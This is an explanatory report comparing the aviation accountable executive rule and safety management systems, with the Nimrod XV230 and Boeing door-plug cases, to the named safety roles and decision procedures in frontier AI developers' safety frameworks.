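# Accountable executives in aviation safety management and named safety roles in frontier AI frameworks

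## Safety management, frontier safety frameworks and what accountability means

An aviation organisation must name one accountable executive, who has final authority over its operations, controls its resources and is ultimately responsible for safety. The role is part of a safety management system (SMS), the organisation-wide policies and processes for finding hazards, controlling risk, checking that the controls work and promoting safety. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, have also created safety roles. They divide the work among chief executives, safety officers, advisory groups, board committees and, at Anthropic, a trust. In both fields the practical question is who controls the resources and can stop a flight or a launch (the release of a model to outside users) when the risk is too high, and who can act if that person does not.

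### The four parts of a safety management system

For most of aviation's history, safety work began after a crash, when investigators established the cause and the industry corrected it. A safety management system (SMS) is meant to find hazards before they cause a crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, adopted its SMS rule for airlines in 2015, and by 2018 every airline under the rule had a system that the agency accepted. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems*, a final rule of 2024, extended the requirement to charter and commuter operators, commercial air tours and certain manufacturers. The eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2025), the current rule in the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists four parts that every SMS must have.

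In its safety policy, an organisation sets its safety objectives, commits resources to them, tells employees how to report hazards and states who answers for what. It must also identify which levels of management may accept risk. Risk acceptance is the decision to go ahead despite residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, and much of what follows concerns who makes that decision.

Safety risk management is the procedure that leads up to that decision. Staff describe the system they are about to change, identify its hazards, estimate how severe and how likely the harm would be, and judge whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add a control and judge again. The FAA's guidance, *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024), states that an airline has to go through this process even to update a manual, although for a new organisational chart the process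 may end when staff tick a box marked "no hazards".

Safety assurance covers the operation once it is running. Managers use audits, investigations and employee reports to check whether the controls work. When they find a shortfall, the FAA wants them to ask whether people are using the control as designed. If people are skipping the training or ignoring the procedure, managers should correct that. If people are doing everything right and the results are still bad, the design is at fault and goes back to risk management. A flowchart in the FAA's *Safety Management System*, a short official summary, also shows the process in the other direction, with risks that a manager has accepted passing into routine monitoring.

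Safety promotion, the remaining part, consists of training and communication. The other parts depend on it because employees need to know that they should report problems and to believe that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake.

The FAA illustrates how an SMS works with an airline whose pilots start to find landings at one airport harder than before. Under an SMS, the pilots report the problem, a manager notices that several reports describe the same thing, and the airline assesses the risk and notifies the airport. Without an SMS, the pilots may keep their observations to themselves, and nobody compares them.

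It is uncertain how much an SMS reduces accidents, even though SMSs are widely used. The FAA counted 215 accidents and 121 deaths among charter and commuter operators between 2015 and 2019, and judged that an SMS could have mitigated 35 of the accidents that involved deaths or serious injuries. This is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and the FAA made it while arguing for the rule. The agency also had reports, which it describes as anecdotal, from companies that had adopted an SMS voluntarily. One company said that its management now acted on high-risk issues within hours. These reports support the idea that an SMS gets information to managers faster, but they do not prove that it reduces deaths.

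### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 2026). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises a comparative analysis by the Oxford AI Governance Institute, which found that the frameworks share an outline but differ in their terms and specificity, and that they seldom refer to the wider literature on risk management.

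The common outline is a sequence of three steps:

1. Evaluate the model. The developer tests whether the model has a capability that the framework treats as a threshold, for instance the ability to give real help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon.
2. Judge the safeguards. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer checks whether its protections are good enough. Anthropic's protections for such weapons include classifiers (programs that screen what goes into and comes out of the model), limits on who gets access, and security controls.
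3. Decide. Someone determines whether the company goes on training the model, uses it internally, launches it, or holds it back.

The part of the frameworks most subject to change is the decision whether to proceed. In the original RSP, Anthropic tied this decision to the earlier steps by committing to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, of February 2026. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that assess the overall risk and explain why it went ahead, and it may go ahead even if it considers the industry-wide risk unacceptably high. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They are less alarmed than some other critics, partly because the old policy already made an exception for when competitors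 continued without equivalent safeguards, and partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would really pause. On balance, they came to prefer the new version because they consider it more honest about what the company would do.

Whatever one thinks of the change, it matters more now who decides. A strict rule such as "no safeguard, no launch" leaves the person applying it little discretion, at least on paper, while a policy of weighing considerations and explaining the decision makes the outcome depend on that person's judgment.

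The three steps correspond mostly to the safety risk management part of an SMS. Pieces of the other parts exist too. At Anthropic, staff can report suspected violations of the RSP through an anonymous channel, and an outside party reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. (The FAA also permits anonymous reports, but points out that nobody can go back to the reporter for details.) But a framework covers only a short list of catastrophic outcomes, whereas an airline must apply its SMS to anything in its operations that could foreseeably contribute to an accident, even the calibration of tools.

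### Responsibility, accountability, authority and independence

People use these words loosely, and in aviation documents too their meanings overlap. The FAA, for example, uses "accountability" for the active involvement of managers and employees in safety, which is broader than the sense needed here. For comparing roles it helps to keep the words apart:

- Responsibility is having a task.
- Accountability is answering for the result.
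- Authority is being able to decide.
- Independence is being free of the interests that one is checking.

Suppose the airline with the difficult landings belongs to a larger travel group and has to choose between suspending the route, paying for extra simulator training, and continuing as before.

A first officer whose task is to report every bad approach on the route has only responsibility. She can't suspend the route, nobody will ask her to explain its safety record, and she is unlikely to be neutral about her own landings.

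The travel group's finance director has authority because he can refuse the money for the simulator, which settles the matter if the airline has no other funds. But he has no safety task, and if an aircraft runs off the runway, probably no one will think to ask him about it. He also has an obvious interest in the route's profits.

Investigators will question the airline's managing director because his name is on the safety policy. If he has delegated every safety task to his subordinates, and the group's head office sets both the routes and the budget, he is accountable but has no safety tasks and no power to decide. His bonus may also depend on ticket sales, in which case he isn't independent either. Regulators wrote the accountable executive rule largely to exclude this combination.

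Independence alone is not enough. A retired accident investigator who follows the airline's incidents out of curiosity has no stake in the route, but she also has no assignment, no vote and nothing to answer for. She may well be right about the landings, but her opinion doesn't affect what the airline does.

Real roles combine these things, and the combinations matter more than roles that have only one of them. An airline's safety manager, who runs the SMS day to day and reports to the accountable executive, has responsibility and some independence but usually no authority over operations. The FAA intends this. Safety staff help other managers find hazards and analyse risks, but they are "not expected to make risk-based decisions", because they may not be the best qualified to make them. The manager who runs an activity accepts its risks, so even the head of a battery workshop may accept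 risks within the workshop. Safety staff instead need a position independent enough to give them direct access to the accountable executive.

That independence has limits, since the safety manager reports problems to the person she works for. People in aviation have long argued about how separate a safety function should be from the business. After the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a review by several aviation authorities recommended that the FAA encourage manufacturers to have a safety function separate from the organisation that designs the aircraft. Such separation protects the safety team's judgement but doesn't give the team the power to stop anything, and the company can still ignore its advice.

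### Four questions for every role

The comparison between aviation and AI developers puts the same four questions to each role, whether a person or a body holds it.

1. Does the holder have the final say over operations? At an airline this means being able to stop the flying. At an AI developer it means being able to stop a launch, and the answer may differ for training a model or using it inside the company. A right to make recommendations does not count, however seriously colleagues take them.
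2. Does the holder control money, staff and equipment? An official who can order a safety test, but has to ask someone else for the people and computers to run it, depends on that someone else. Under the eCFR text the accountable executive must control both the financial and the human resources that operations require. For AI developers equipment deserves a separate mention, since training and testing a frontier model both take large amounts of computing capacity.
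3. Can the holder delegate the responsibility? Anyone at the top of a large organisation delegates tasks, and US rules oblige the accountable executive to appoint managers who run the SMS on his behalf. The test is whether the holder still answers for safety after handing over the work. Here "no" is the reassuring answer.
4. Can anyone outside the organisation act against the holder or the organisation? A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it belongs to the same company. A regulator or a court does not, and can act when everyone inside agrees on a bad decision.

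A role can do well on some of these and badly on others. Someone who has the final say but no resources may be able to stop an unsafe launch, but can't make it safe. If they control resources but don't have the final say, they can pay for better safeguards, but a colleague can still launch without them.

### Why the comparison is reasonable, and one limit

Aircraft and AI models fail in very different ways, but aviation's rules are relevant to AI partly because both technologies are complex. The FAA cited the growing complexity of the airspace as a reason for extending its SMS rule. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses a standard definition of a safety-critical system, one whose failure could cause loss of life or significant property damage, and concludes that frontier AI meets it in some deployment contexts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve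 AI developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

The other part is commercial pressure to proceed. An airline that suspends a route loses the fares and may lose passengers to a rival. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pause commitment. It argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also conceded that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. An airline manager who would have to cancel flights after finding a hazard is in much the same position. Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress. If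 they are right, it matters even more who inside such a company can say no, and what consequences they would face for doing so.

The comparison has a serious limit, however, because a US airline needs a certificate to operate, while an American AI developer needs none to launch a model. The eCFR text defines the accountable executive by reference to the operations that the airline's certificate permits. The FAA gives the airline considerable freedom in designing its SMS, but if the system and the executive both fail, it can suspend the certificate and ground the airline. AI developers' frameworks began as voluntary documents, and although lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since drawn on them, none of those jurisdictions requires a developer to obtain a licence before launch. An AI company could therefore give an executive the same control over money and staff and the same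 final say, but the role would still lack the outside authority that enforces it in aviation.

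## What aviation rules require of the accountable executive

In the United States, section 5.25(a) of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR, the aviation title) defines the accountable executive by four criteria. One person must meet all four, whatever their other functions. The rest of section 5.25 lists the executive's duties and provides for managers to help with them, and section 5.23 covers who may accept risk.

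### The four clauses

Part 5 of 14 CFR, which contains the SMS rules, requires the accountable executive to be the final authority over the operations authorised by the organisation's certificate. Nobody else in the company can have the power to overrule the executive on whether the flying continues. The executive need not be the sole authority, so captains can still delay departures and maintenance managers can still hold back aircraft without asking anyone at the top. The executive also needs no power over the company's other businesses, such as hotels. Part 5 assigns no task to the board or the shareholders, though presumably they can still dismiss an executive whose decisions they dislike.

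The executive must also control the financial resources that the operations require. These cover fuel, spare parts, leases and wages, so they are much broader than a safety budget. An executive who wants more inspections can therefore pay for them with money the airline had planned to spend on something else. However, the FAA sets no minimum sum, and Part 5 does not define "controls". A chief operating officer who can spend freely up to a limit, but needs the finance director's signature above it, has control for most purposes, but perhaps not when an important decision exceeds that limit.

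A separate clause requires the accountable executive to control human resources. An airline with plenty of money may still have no qualified mechanic free for an inspection, and an executive who can't reassign mechanics will have trouble getting it done.

Finally, the executive "retains ultimate responsibility" for the safety performance of the operations. "Retains" implies that the executive stays responsible even though other people will do much of the work. "Safety performance" here means what the organisation actually achieves, measured against its own safety objectives. The executive therefore answers for results against targets in a policy that he signed himself, and easy targets would make that responsibility less demanding. In its guidance, the FAA tries to limit this by asking for measurable objectives, and in its instructions to inspectors it describes goals such as zero accidents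 as being of limited value for managing safety.

Part 5 attaches no personal penalty to this responsibility. It places most duties on the organisation that holds the certificate and fairly few on the executive.

### The executive's duties and the safety manager's

Under section 5.25(b) the accountable executive must:

- ensure that the SMS is properly implemented and is working in all the relevant areas
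- develop and sign the safety policy
- communicate the policy throughout the organisation
- review the policy regularly
- review safety performance regularly, and direct the actions necessary to correct it where it is substandard

The safety policy, which the accountable executive signs, must include a clear commitment to provide the resources for the SMS, including money. It must also include a code of ethics that makes clear that safety is the organisation's highest priority, and an emergency response plan, which the executive must approve.

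Reviewing safety performance is the duty most likely to cause friction, because the executive must act on the findings. The organisation decides how often these reviews take place. The FAA's advisory circular for operators, *AC 120-92D* (2024), notes that Part 5 does not define "regularly" for reviews of the safety policy. Under the circular, each organisation should choose an interval that suits its size and keep evidence that the executive carried out the review.

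The managers whom the executive designates under section 5.25(c) coordinate the safety management system, help others find hazards and analyse risks, monitor whether risk controls work, see to training and communication, and report regularly to the executive. This is the safety manager's job, although the US rule does not use that title and several people may share the work. An airline may also give these managers the power to stop a flight or spend the airline's money, but Part 5 does not require it to.

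Safety management arrangements vary with the size of the airline. When the FAA wrote its first SMS rule, the rule covered about 90 airlines. A third had ten aircraft or fewer, and a tenth had more than 270. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015) describes what airlines did in a voluntary pilot project. At the larger ones, a flight safety department reported directly to the accountable executive. Each division typically had a safety committee under its most senior manager and a working group of staff for daily work. Most of the airlines also had a company-wide committee with members such as the chief executive or the president. The FAA thought the director of safety might be the only support staff available at a small airline, and that managers there could form a committee when they needed one.

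The rules and guidance together give the following division between what the executive can hand to others and what he has to keep.

| Task or power | Can the executive hand it over? |
|---|---|
| Running the SMS from day to day | Yes, to the managers he designates |
| Accepting a risk within one area of the operation | Yes, to the levels of management that the organisation identifies |
| Taking charge in an emergency | Yes, under a plan that he has approved |
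| Signing the declaration to the FAA that the SMS complies | Yes, another senior manager may sign |
| Signing the safety policy | No |
| Reviewing safety performance | Others can collect the data and report, but he must take part in the review |
| Final authority, and control of money and staff | No, because he would no longer meet the definition |
| Ultimate responsibility for safety performance | No |

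Only the executive may sign the policy, but another senior manager may sign the declaration, even though it is a legal document. This is probably because the declaration is made on behalf of the organisation, whereas the policy is meant to show employees that the person in charge is personally committed.

An airline that contracts out its aircraft maintenance does not have to make the contractor adopt a safety management system, but the FAA states that the contract does not relieve the airline of its own responsibilities.

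### Which managers may accept risk

Section 5.23(b), a single sentence, requires identifying the levels of management that may accept risk. The FAA text still contained it in February 2026.

Part 5 doesn't prescribe a scale. A typical scheme might let a department head accept low and moderate risks and reserve high ones for the accountable executive, but an airline could divide them differently. The FAA allows "process owners", as well as the managers who run an activity, to accept its risks. A process owner is the person who has to make sure that some part of the operation is safe, and may not appear as a manager on the organisational chart. The FAA found from experience that it needed the term, because without it small decisions about changing a procedure tended to go to people too senior for them.

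The FAA's instructions to its inspectors seem to give two people final authority over the same question. They describe the process owner as having final authority to accept risks within a process area, and the accountable executive as having final authority over operations. The most sensible reading is that a process owner can accept a risk in his area without anyone's consent, but the executive can still stop the operation or order a further safeguard. If so, most risk acceptance at an airline happens without the executive's knowledge, and he controls it only by choosing the levels of authority, reading the reports and intervening.

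No manager at any level can accept a risk instead of complying with another regulation. The FAA tells its inspectors that an organisation may not use its SMS to avoid or delay complying with a legal requirement. The airline also needs a plan for emergencies in which the usual decision-makers are absent. The FAA wants the plan to set a line of succession where one is required, so that somebody with enough authority can go on accepting or refusing risks. The plan does not address bad decisions by an executive who is present.

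### Why the FAA insisted on one person

In 2010, Congress ordered the FAA to require every airline to have an SMS, and the FAA published its proposal that November. It received 69 sets of comments, and several commenters objected to the accountable executive requirement, for different reasons.

Bombardier, the aircraft manufacturer, complained that the proposal did not let a company divide tasks among several executives according to its size and complexity. The Air Transport Association, the main trade body for US airlines, wanted the FAA to drop the executive's responsibility for implementing the SMS. It and the associations of regional airlines and of smaller carriers argued that this responsibility belonged with the safety manager, whom the proposal called the safety management representative. Cessna and the consultancy Futron asked the FAA to better define or remove the executive's authority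 over operations and resources. Futron also argued that the executive should be outside the normal safety chain and directly involved in operations. The pilots' union supported having a single accountable executive.

The FAA kept the requirement that the executive be "a single, identifiable person" with final authority and responsibility for safety performance, because this would ensure that top management was closely involved in overseeing safety. It clarified that the executive must be able to organise, direct and control the airline's activities, and to allocate the resources that make safety controls effective.

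That brief answer rests on reasoning about how an SMS should be designed, and the FAA did not support it with a comparison between airlines that had one accountable executive and airlines that had several. The FAA estimated that an SMS could have mitigated 123 airline accidents between the 2001 and 2010 fiscal years. It also estimated that over ten years the rule would cost $224.3 million, excluding whatever airlines would spend on fixing the problems they found, and bring benefits of between $205 million and $472.3 million. These estimates are for the whole SMS, so they don't show whether one accountable executive is better than two.

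The argument is still good against the trade associations. If the safety manager alone were responsible for implementing the SMS, responsibility would fall on someone who controls neither the aircraft nor the budget. Top management could underfund the system and then hold the safety manager responsible for the result. Bombardier's objection is weaker than it looks, because the executive can delegate nearly all the tasks while remaining the only person with final responsibility.

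The accountable executive meets roughly half of what Futron wanted. The executive is in the operational chain because they have final authority over operations, but they aren't outside the safety chain, since the safety manager reports to them.

The FAA insisted on a single accountable executive but was much more flexible about the safety manager. It had proposed a single management representative, but commenters asked why a company could not decide for itself how to organise the work, and the FAA agreed. It still thought that one representative was in principle the most direct way to establish responsibility for the system, but it didn't want to prescribe one structure for such different airlines. The final rule requires "sufficient management personnel", which can range from a team to an accountable executive who does the work as an additional duty.

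The flight attendants' union worried that ordinary employees would only supply reports and have no part in decisions. The FAA did not give employees a vote, but replied that some airlines include them in decision-making and that an airline which puts them on safety boards or working groups must train them for that role.

### The 2024 extension and its deadlines

The 2024 rule extends the same definition of the accountable executive to more operators and manufacturers. Congress had required part of this extension. In 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes, it passed a law ordering the FAA to require an SMS from any manufacturer that holds both a type certificate, which approves a design, and a production certificate, which approves its manufacture. The FAA chose to add charter operators, air tour operators, manufacturers that license a design from another company, and companies that license their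 designs to others.

| Organisation | What it must do, and by when |
|---|---|
| Airlines that already had an SMS | Revise it to meet the new rules by 28 May 2025 |
| Existing charter and commuter operators and air tours | Have an SMS, and declare to the FAA that it complies, by 28 May 2027 |
| Existing manufacturers covered by the rule, and companies that already license their designs out | Submit a plan by 28 November 2024 and implement the SMS by 28 May 2027 |
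| Applicants for authority to fly as an airline, charter operator or air tour | Develop and implement an SMS as part of the application |
| Manufacturers applying for a production certificate, and companies newly licensing out a design | Implement the SMS within 36 months of submitting a plan |

The FAA first proposed giving existing charter and air tour operators 24 months to comply, then extended this to 36. Many of them therefore do not need an accountable executive until 2027, so most of the evidence on how the role works has to come from airlines.

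The rule applies even to a company with a single pilot who performs every function necessary for safe flight. The FAA exempts such a pilot from designating managers, identifying levels of risk acceptance and communicating the safety policy. The definition in section 5.25(a) still applies, so the pilot is the company's accountable executive and has to sign a safety policy.

### The ICAO, EU and Canadian versions

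The FAA modelled its rules on Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the international safety management standard published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Annex 19 requires an organisation to identify an accountable executive who is accountable on its behalf for implementing and maintaining an effective SMS. This duty is narrower than the American one because it covers the management system and not the safety of the operations themselves. The requirement sets no conditions about money, staff or final authority, but ICAO's *Safety Management Manual*, which is guidance, describes the accountable executive as someone at the highest level of the organisation who can take decisions on its behalf and controls its financial and human resources. Annex 19 separately requires a safety manager, and requires the organisation to define which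 levels of management may decide whether a risk is tolerable. The FAA's section 5.23(b) nearly copies that last provision.

ICAO's governing council adopted Amendment 2 to Annex 19 on 23 June 2025, according to *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (ICAO, 2025), a letter to member governments. *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (ICAO, 2025) includes the amendment among the changes now in effect, and it becomes applicable on 26 November 2026. It extends SMS requirements to certified heliports, operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, and the approved organisations that maintain those aircraft. It also recommends that governments consider an SMS for other parts of aviation, such as ground handling. For organisations that already have an SMS, the letter describes changes to risk management and the management of safety performance, and does not list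 the accountable executive among them. Governments can depart from the standards if they notify ICAO, so an airline has to check its national rules.

In the EU the role is called the accountable manager. Rule ORO.GEN.210 requires an operator to appoint one with the authority for ensuring that all activities can be financed and carried out in accordance with the applicable requirements. The accountable manager is also responsible for establishing and maintaining an effective management system. The financing condition differs slightly from the American one, which requires the executive to control the resources. An accountable manager might instead obtain the money from a parent company. The European wording has the advantage of linking money to compliance, so a manager who can pay for the flights but not for the required maintenance clearly fails the test. However, the rule has no separate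 condition about staff and doesn't describe the accountable manager as the final authority over operations. The operator must also nominate people to ensure that it complies with the rules, and they are ultimately responsible to the accountable manager.

Section 106.02 of the Canadian Aviation Regulations is closer to the American rule. The certificate holder appoints an accountable executive who is responsible for operations under the certificate and accountable on the holder's behalf for meeting the regulations. The appointee must have control of the necessary financial and human resources. Within 30 days of appointment, the executive must also send the Minister of Transport a signed statement accepting the responsibilities of the position. This makes it hard for executives to argue later that they did not know what the position involved. The FAA does not require an equivalent statement.

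| Rules | Money and staff | Final say over operations | The regulator's part in the appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Must control both | Yes | Records the name |
| ICAO | Guidance expects control of both | Guidance expects authority to decide for the organisation | Depends on national rules |
| EU | Must be able to ensure that activities are financed | Not stated in these words | Approves changes to the lines of accountability |
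| Canada | Must control both before appointment | Responsible for the operations | Receives the name and a signed acceptance |

None of these rules requires the accountable executive to be the chief executive. The role depends on the person's powers, as the American wording, "irrespective of other functions", makes explicit. According to ICAO's manual, the accountable executive will typically be the chief executive, and the FAA assumes that in a small company it will be the owner or the most senior manager. The choice is harder in a large group, where the president of a subsidiary airline may run it from day to day while the group's chief executive decides how much money it gets. The president would need real control of that money to take the role, while the group's chief executive would already have it but might know little about the flying.

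The appointment does not need the FAA's acceptance either. The FAA's *SMS Implementation for 14 CFR Parts 121 and 135 Certificate Holders* (2026) instructs inspectors to enter the accountable executive's name in a database, but they do not need to add it to the operations specifications, the document that sets out what an airline may do. When a charter operator declares that its SMS complies, the FAA acknowledges receiving the declaration, which does not amount to approving the SMS. Inspectors check how the system performs later, during routine surveillance. Under the 2015 rule, the FAA had to approve each airline's plan for implementing its SMS. It still approves such plans for manufacturers, but existing airlines' revisions to their systems no longer need its acceptance.

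The EU gives regulators somewhat more influence at this stage. An operator needs prior approval for a change that affects its lines of responsibility and accountability, including the accountable manager's direct accountability for safety. In Canada, an operator must notify the Minister of the name, but the Minister doesn't have to approve it. The American and Canadian approach saves work, but a company could name somebody with an impressive title and no control of the budget. The regulator might not discover this until an inspector asked who had refused to pay for something.

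### A request to take aircraft out of service

A hypothetical American airline has twelve aircraft of the same type. Mechanics report worn cargo door latches on two of them. The safety manager compares the reports and asks the airline to take all twelve out of service, three at a time, for inspections beyond those in the maintenance programme. The inspections will take eight days, and the airline will have to cancel flights.

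She first has to find out whether the inspections really are extra. If the FAA has already ordered them, or the maintenance programme requires them, the airline must carry them out, and no manager can accept the risk of leaving them undone.

The safety manager can help the maintenance department analyse the risk and can recommend extra inspections. She can't order them unless the airline has given her that power, which it doesn't have to do.

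The director of maintenance is the process owner. He can order the inspections if his authority covers holding back airworthy aircraft and his budget covers the overtime. He can also decide against them if the airline's safety policy allows someone at his level to accept a risk of this size. But most of the cost is probably lost fares, which concern the commercial and operations departments, and their managers may well disagree with him. If they do, or if the risk is too large for him to accept, the decision goes to the accountable executive.

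The accountable executive has final authority over operations, so he can order the inspections even if other managers disagree. He can also take money from another part of the budget and mechanics from other work, so he decides which part of the airline gets less.

If the director of maintenance refuses, he is accountable for accepting the risk. The safety manager can tell the accountable executive directly that she disagrees. The executive may then reverse the decision or let it stand, but he keeps the ultimate responsibility for safety either way. He can hardly argue after an accident that the matter was the director's, since he could have overruled the director.

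If the accountable executive himself rejects the safety manager's advice, he answers for that decision. Under Part 5, the safety manager then has no one else to ask, because the rule contains no procedure for appealing to the board. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the FAA that the executive rejected her advice. The airline must keep the records of its risk assessment, and the FAA can ask to see them. The airline may also have to notify the aircraft's manufacturer of the hazard, because the FAA requires airlines to notify outside parties who could address a hazard in the operating environment.

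The case is harder if the accountable executive agrees to the inspections but the parent company's finance director refuses to pay for them. The executive can still keep the aircraft grounded, since that requires authority and no budget, but he can't get them inspected and flying again. The parent company also has more reason to pressure him each day they stay grounded. If he cannot get the money, he does not control the financial resources that the operations require, and the airline has named the wrong person. For the same reason, he would fail the EU's financing test for an accountable manager, and a Canadian airline should never have appointed him.

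## How the accountable executive rule has worked in practice

A regulation can require one person to control the money and have the final say, but often only a failure shows whether anyone does. The British military lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006 after several organisations had shared the work of establishing its safety. Boeing had a safety management system when a door plug blew out of one of its new aircraft in 2024, though no regulation required one. When the timetable of IndiGo, India's largest airline, collapsed in December 2025, the regulator had a named accountable manager to write to. Because these cases are all failures, they are poor evidence of how often the role prevents one, but better evidence of what happens to the people in charge afterwards.

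### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod, XV230, caught fire during a mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The defence secretary later asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider issues, and after nearly two years he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) explained that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. He called this a purely technical failure but said the deeper causes were organisational and managerial.

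Much of Haddon-Cave's criticism concerned the safety case, a structured written argument that the aircraft was safe enough to fly. The RAF had flown this version of the Nimrod since 1979, but the safety case dated only from 2005. BAE Systems, the defence manufacturer, drew it up with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and the technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. It was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He held BAE Systems substantially responsible.

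The division of work probably made the errors easier to miss. BAE Systems knew the aircraft but didn't fly it. The project team could presumably have refused to accept the safety case, but it depended on BAE Systems for much of the content. QinetiQ was there because it was independent, and its presence could reassure the others. Each could blame the other two if the safety case was wrong, and none had the powers of an American accountable executive.

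Haddon-Cave's terms of reference, reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, included assessing where responsibility lay, and he named individuals as well as organisations. According to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, he judged people by the standards reasonably expected of their rank and role, and named them only where he thought it necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, Pennington pointed out that the review was not a public inquiry with statutory powers and that it worked from ministry premises with some ministry staff, but he thought that naming the incompetent left no doubt about its independence.

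Haddon-Cave could publish names but had no power to punish anyone. He also had to work out, three years after the fire, who should have been accountable for the aircraft. A rule requiring an accountable executive settles much of that question in advance.

British military aviation then created duty holders, named commanders who answer for flying safety in their part of the forces. *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK's military flying regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), shows the heads of the navy, army and air force as the senior duty holders. By then the MAA regulated more than 390 organisations. It supervised industry as well as the forces, and had issued 91 approvals to organisations that design aircraft and equipment.

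A senior duty holder's power to stop flying probably depends as much on rank as on the title. A service chief commands the crews, so he can presumably ground a fleet with an ordinary order, and he has a reason to, because he answers for the risk. But the Secretary of State is above him and may want the mission flown. An American accountable executive has no such superior inside the airline.

The service chiefs' control of resources looks weaker still. The MAA's chart shows the duty holders separately from the finance organisations and from Defence Equipment and Support, which buys and supports the forces' equipment. The chart labels Defence Equipment and Support "duty holder facing", which suggests that it serves the duty holders without necessarily taking orders from them. If so, a duty holder could ground an aircraft with a leaking fuel system but might have to ask somebody else to pay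 for the repair.

### Boeing's voluntary system

Regulations did not require Boeing to have an SMS, but the company had promised the FAA one in a legal settlement. When the FAA asked manufacturers in 2009 about a possible SMS rule, Boeing replied that it liked the principles but expected little benefit to its own safety. The exchange appears in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, written by a panel that Congress ordered after the 737 MAX crashes.

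*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, describes how Boeing adopted an SMS. In 2015 Boeing agreed to implement one as part of a settlement that resolved allegations from 13 FAA enforcement investigations. The FAA accepted the system in December 2020, and it began operating in June 2021. A 2024 regulation makes an SMS compulsory for Boeing and gives the company until 2027 to comply.

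When Boeing built the accident aircraft in 2023, no regulation required it to name an accountable executive. The FAA had accepted Boeing's voluntary safety management system as meeting the intent of Part 5, so somebody presumably had the role. But the company's reforms after the MAX crashes had divided responsibility for safety among several offices. The board set up a permanent safety committee, and all engineers now reported through the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. From 2021 a chief aerospace safety officer led the safety programme and also reported to the chief engineer. Part 5 requires the managers who run a safety management system to report regularly to the accountable executive on its performance, but it does not require a direct reporting line. If Boeing's accountable executive was the chief executive, the safety officer's formal line to him ran through the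 chief engineer.

The FAA panel had members from the agency itself, NASA, airlines, unions, universities and other manufacturers. Between March 2023 and February 2024 they read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. They observed a disconnect between senior management and other employees on safety culture, and found that many employees did not know what the SMS was for. Several of their 27 findings and other observations concern the difference between a formal role and actual power:

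- Boeing had detailed procedures for assessing product decisions under its SMS. It had none for working out which business decisions affect safety, or how to assess them.
- Boeing had given new supervisors to the engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf, so that they would be independent of the design teams. Some of these engineers hardly ever dealt with the new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.
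- A manager who decided employees' pay and promotion might also have to investigate a safety report from within his own reporting chain.
- Product safety made up about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022. It was a third of an operational score weighted at 15%, or 5 percentage points out of a total award of 116%.

Only 4% of the award depended on safety, which is a rough guide to how much money the board attached to it. The long-term incentive programme also required executives to complete SMS training, and they have other reasons to avoid accidents, which are very expensive. During the panel's review, Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" in 2022 to "safety is our foundation" in August 2023. By then, Congress had already told the FAA to require manufacturers to have a code of ethics that makes safety the highest priority.

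On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 climbing through about 14,830 feet lost a door plug, the part that fills an unused exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. In the factory, Boeing staff had opened the plug so that workers could repair nearby rivets, which meant taking out four bolts. Nobody created the removal record that would have led to an inspection, and someone closed the plug without putting the bolts back.

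Boeing's instructions for such records were more than 50 pages long, and the company had revised them 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, the instructions came up in 16 compliance issues with the FAA. Senior managers knew of the problem and started a risk assessment under the SMS in June 2023, but they had not finished it when the aircraft left the factory.

Boeing had also hired many people with no manufacturing experience, and a vice president estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from close to 50% to 25 or 30%. The head of quality did not know of any risk assessment of this change in staffing. Boeing did review its readiness whenever it planned to change the production rate, but the NTSB found that these reviews considered issues that affected its ability to build aircraft, such as parts supply and available labour.

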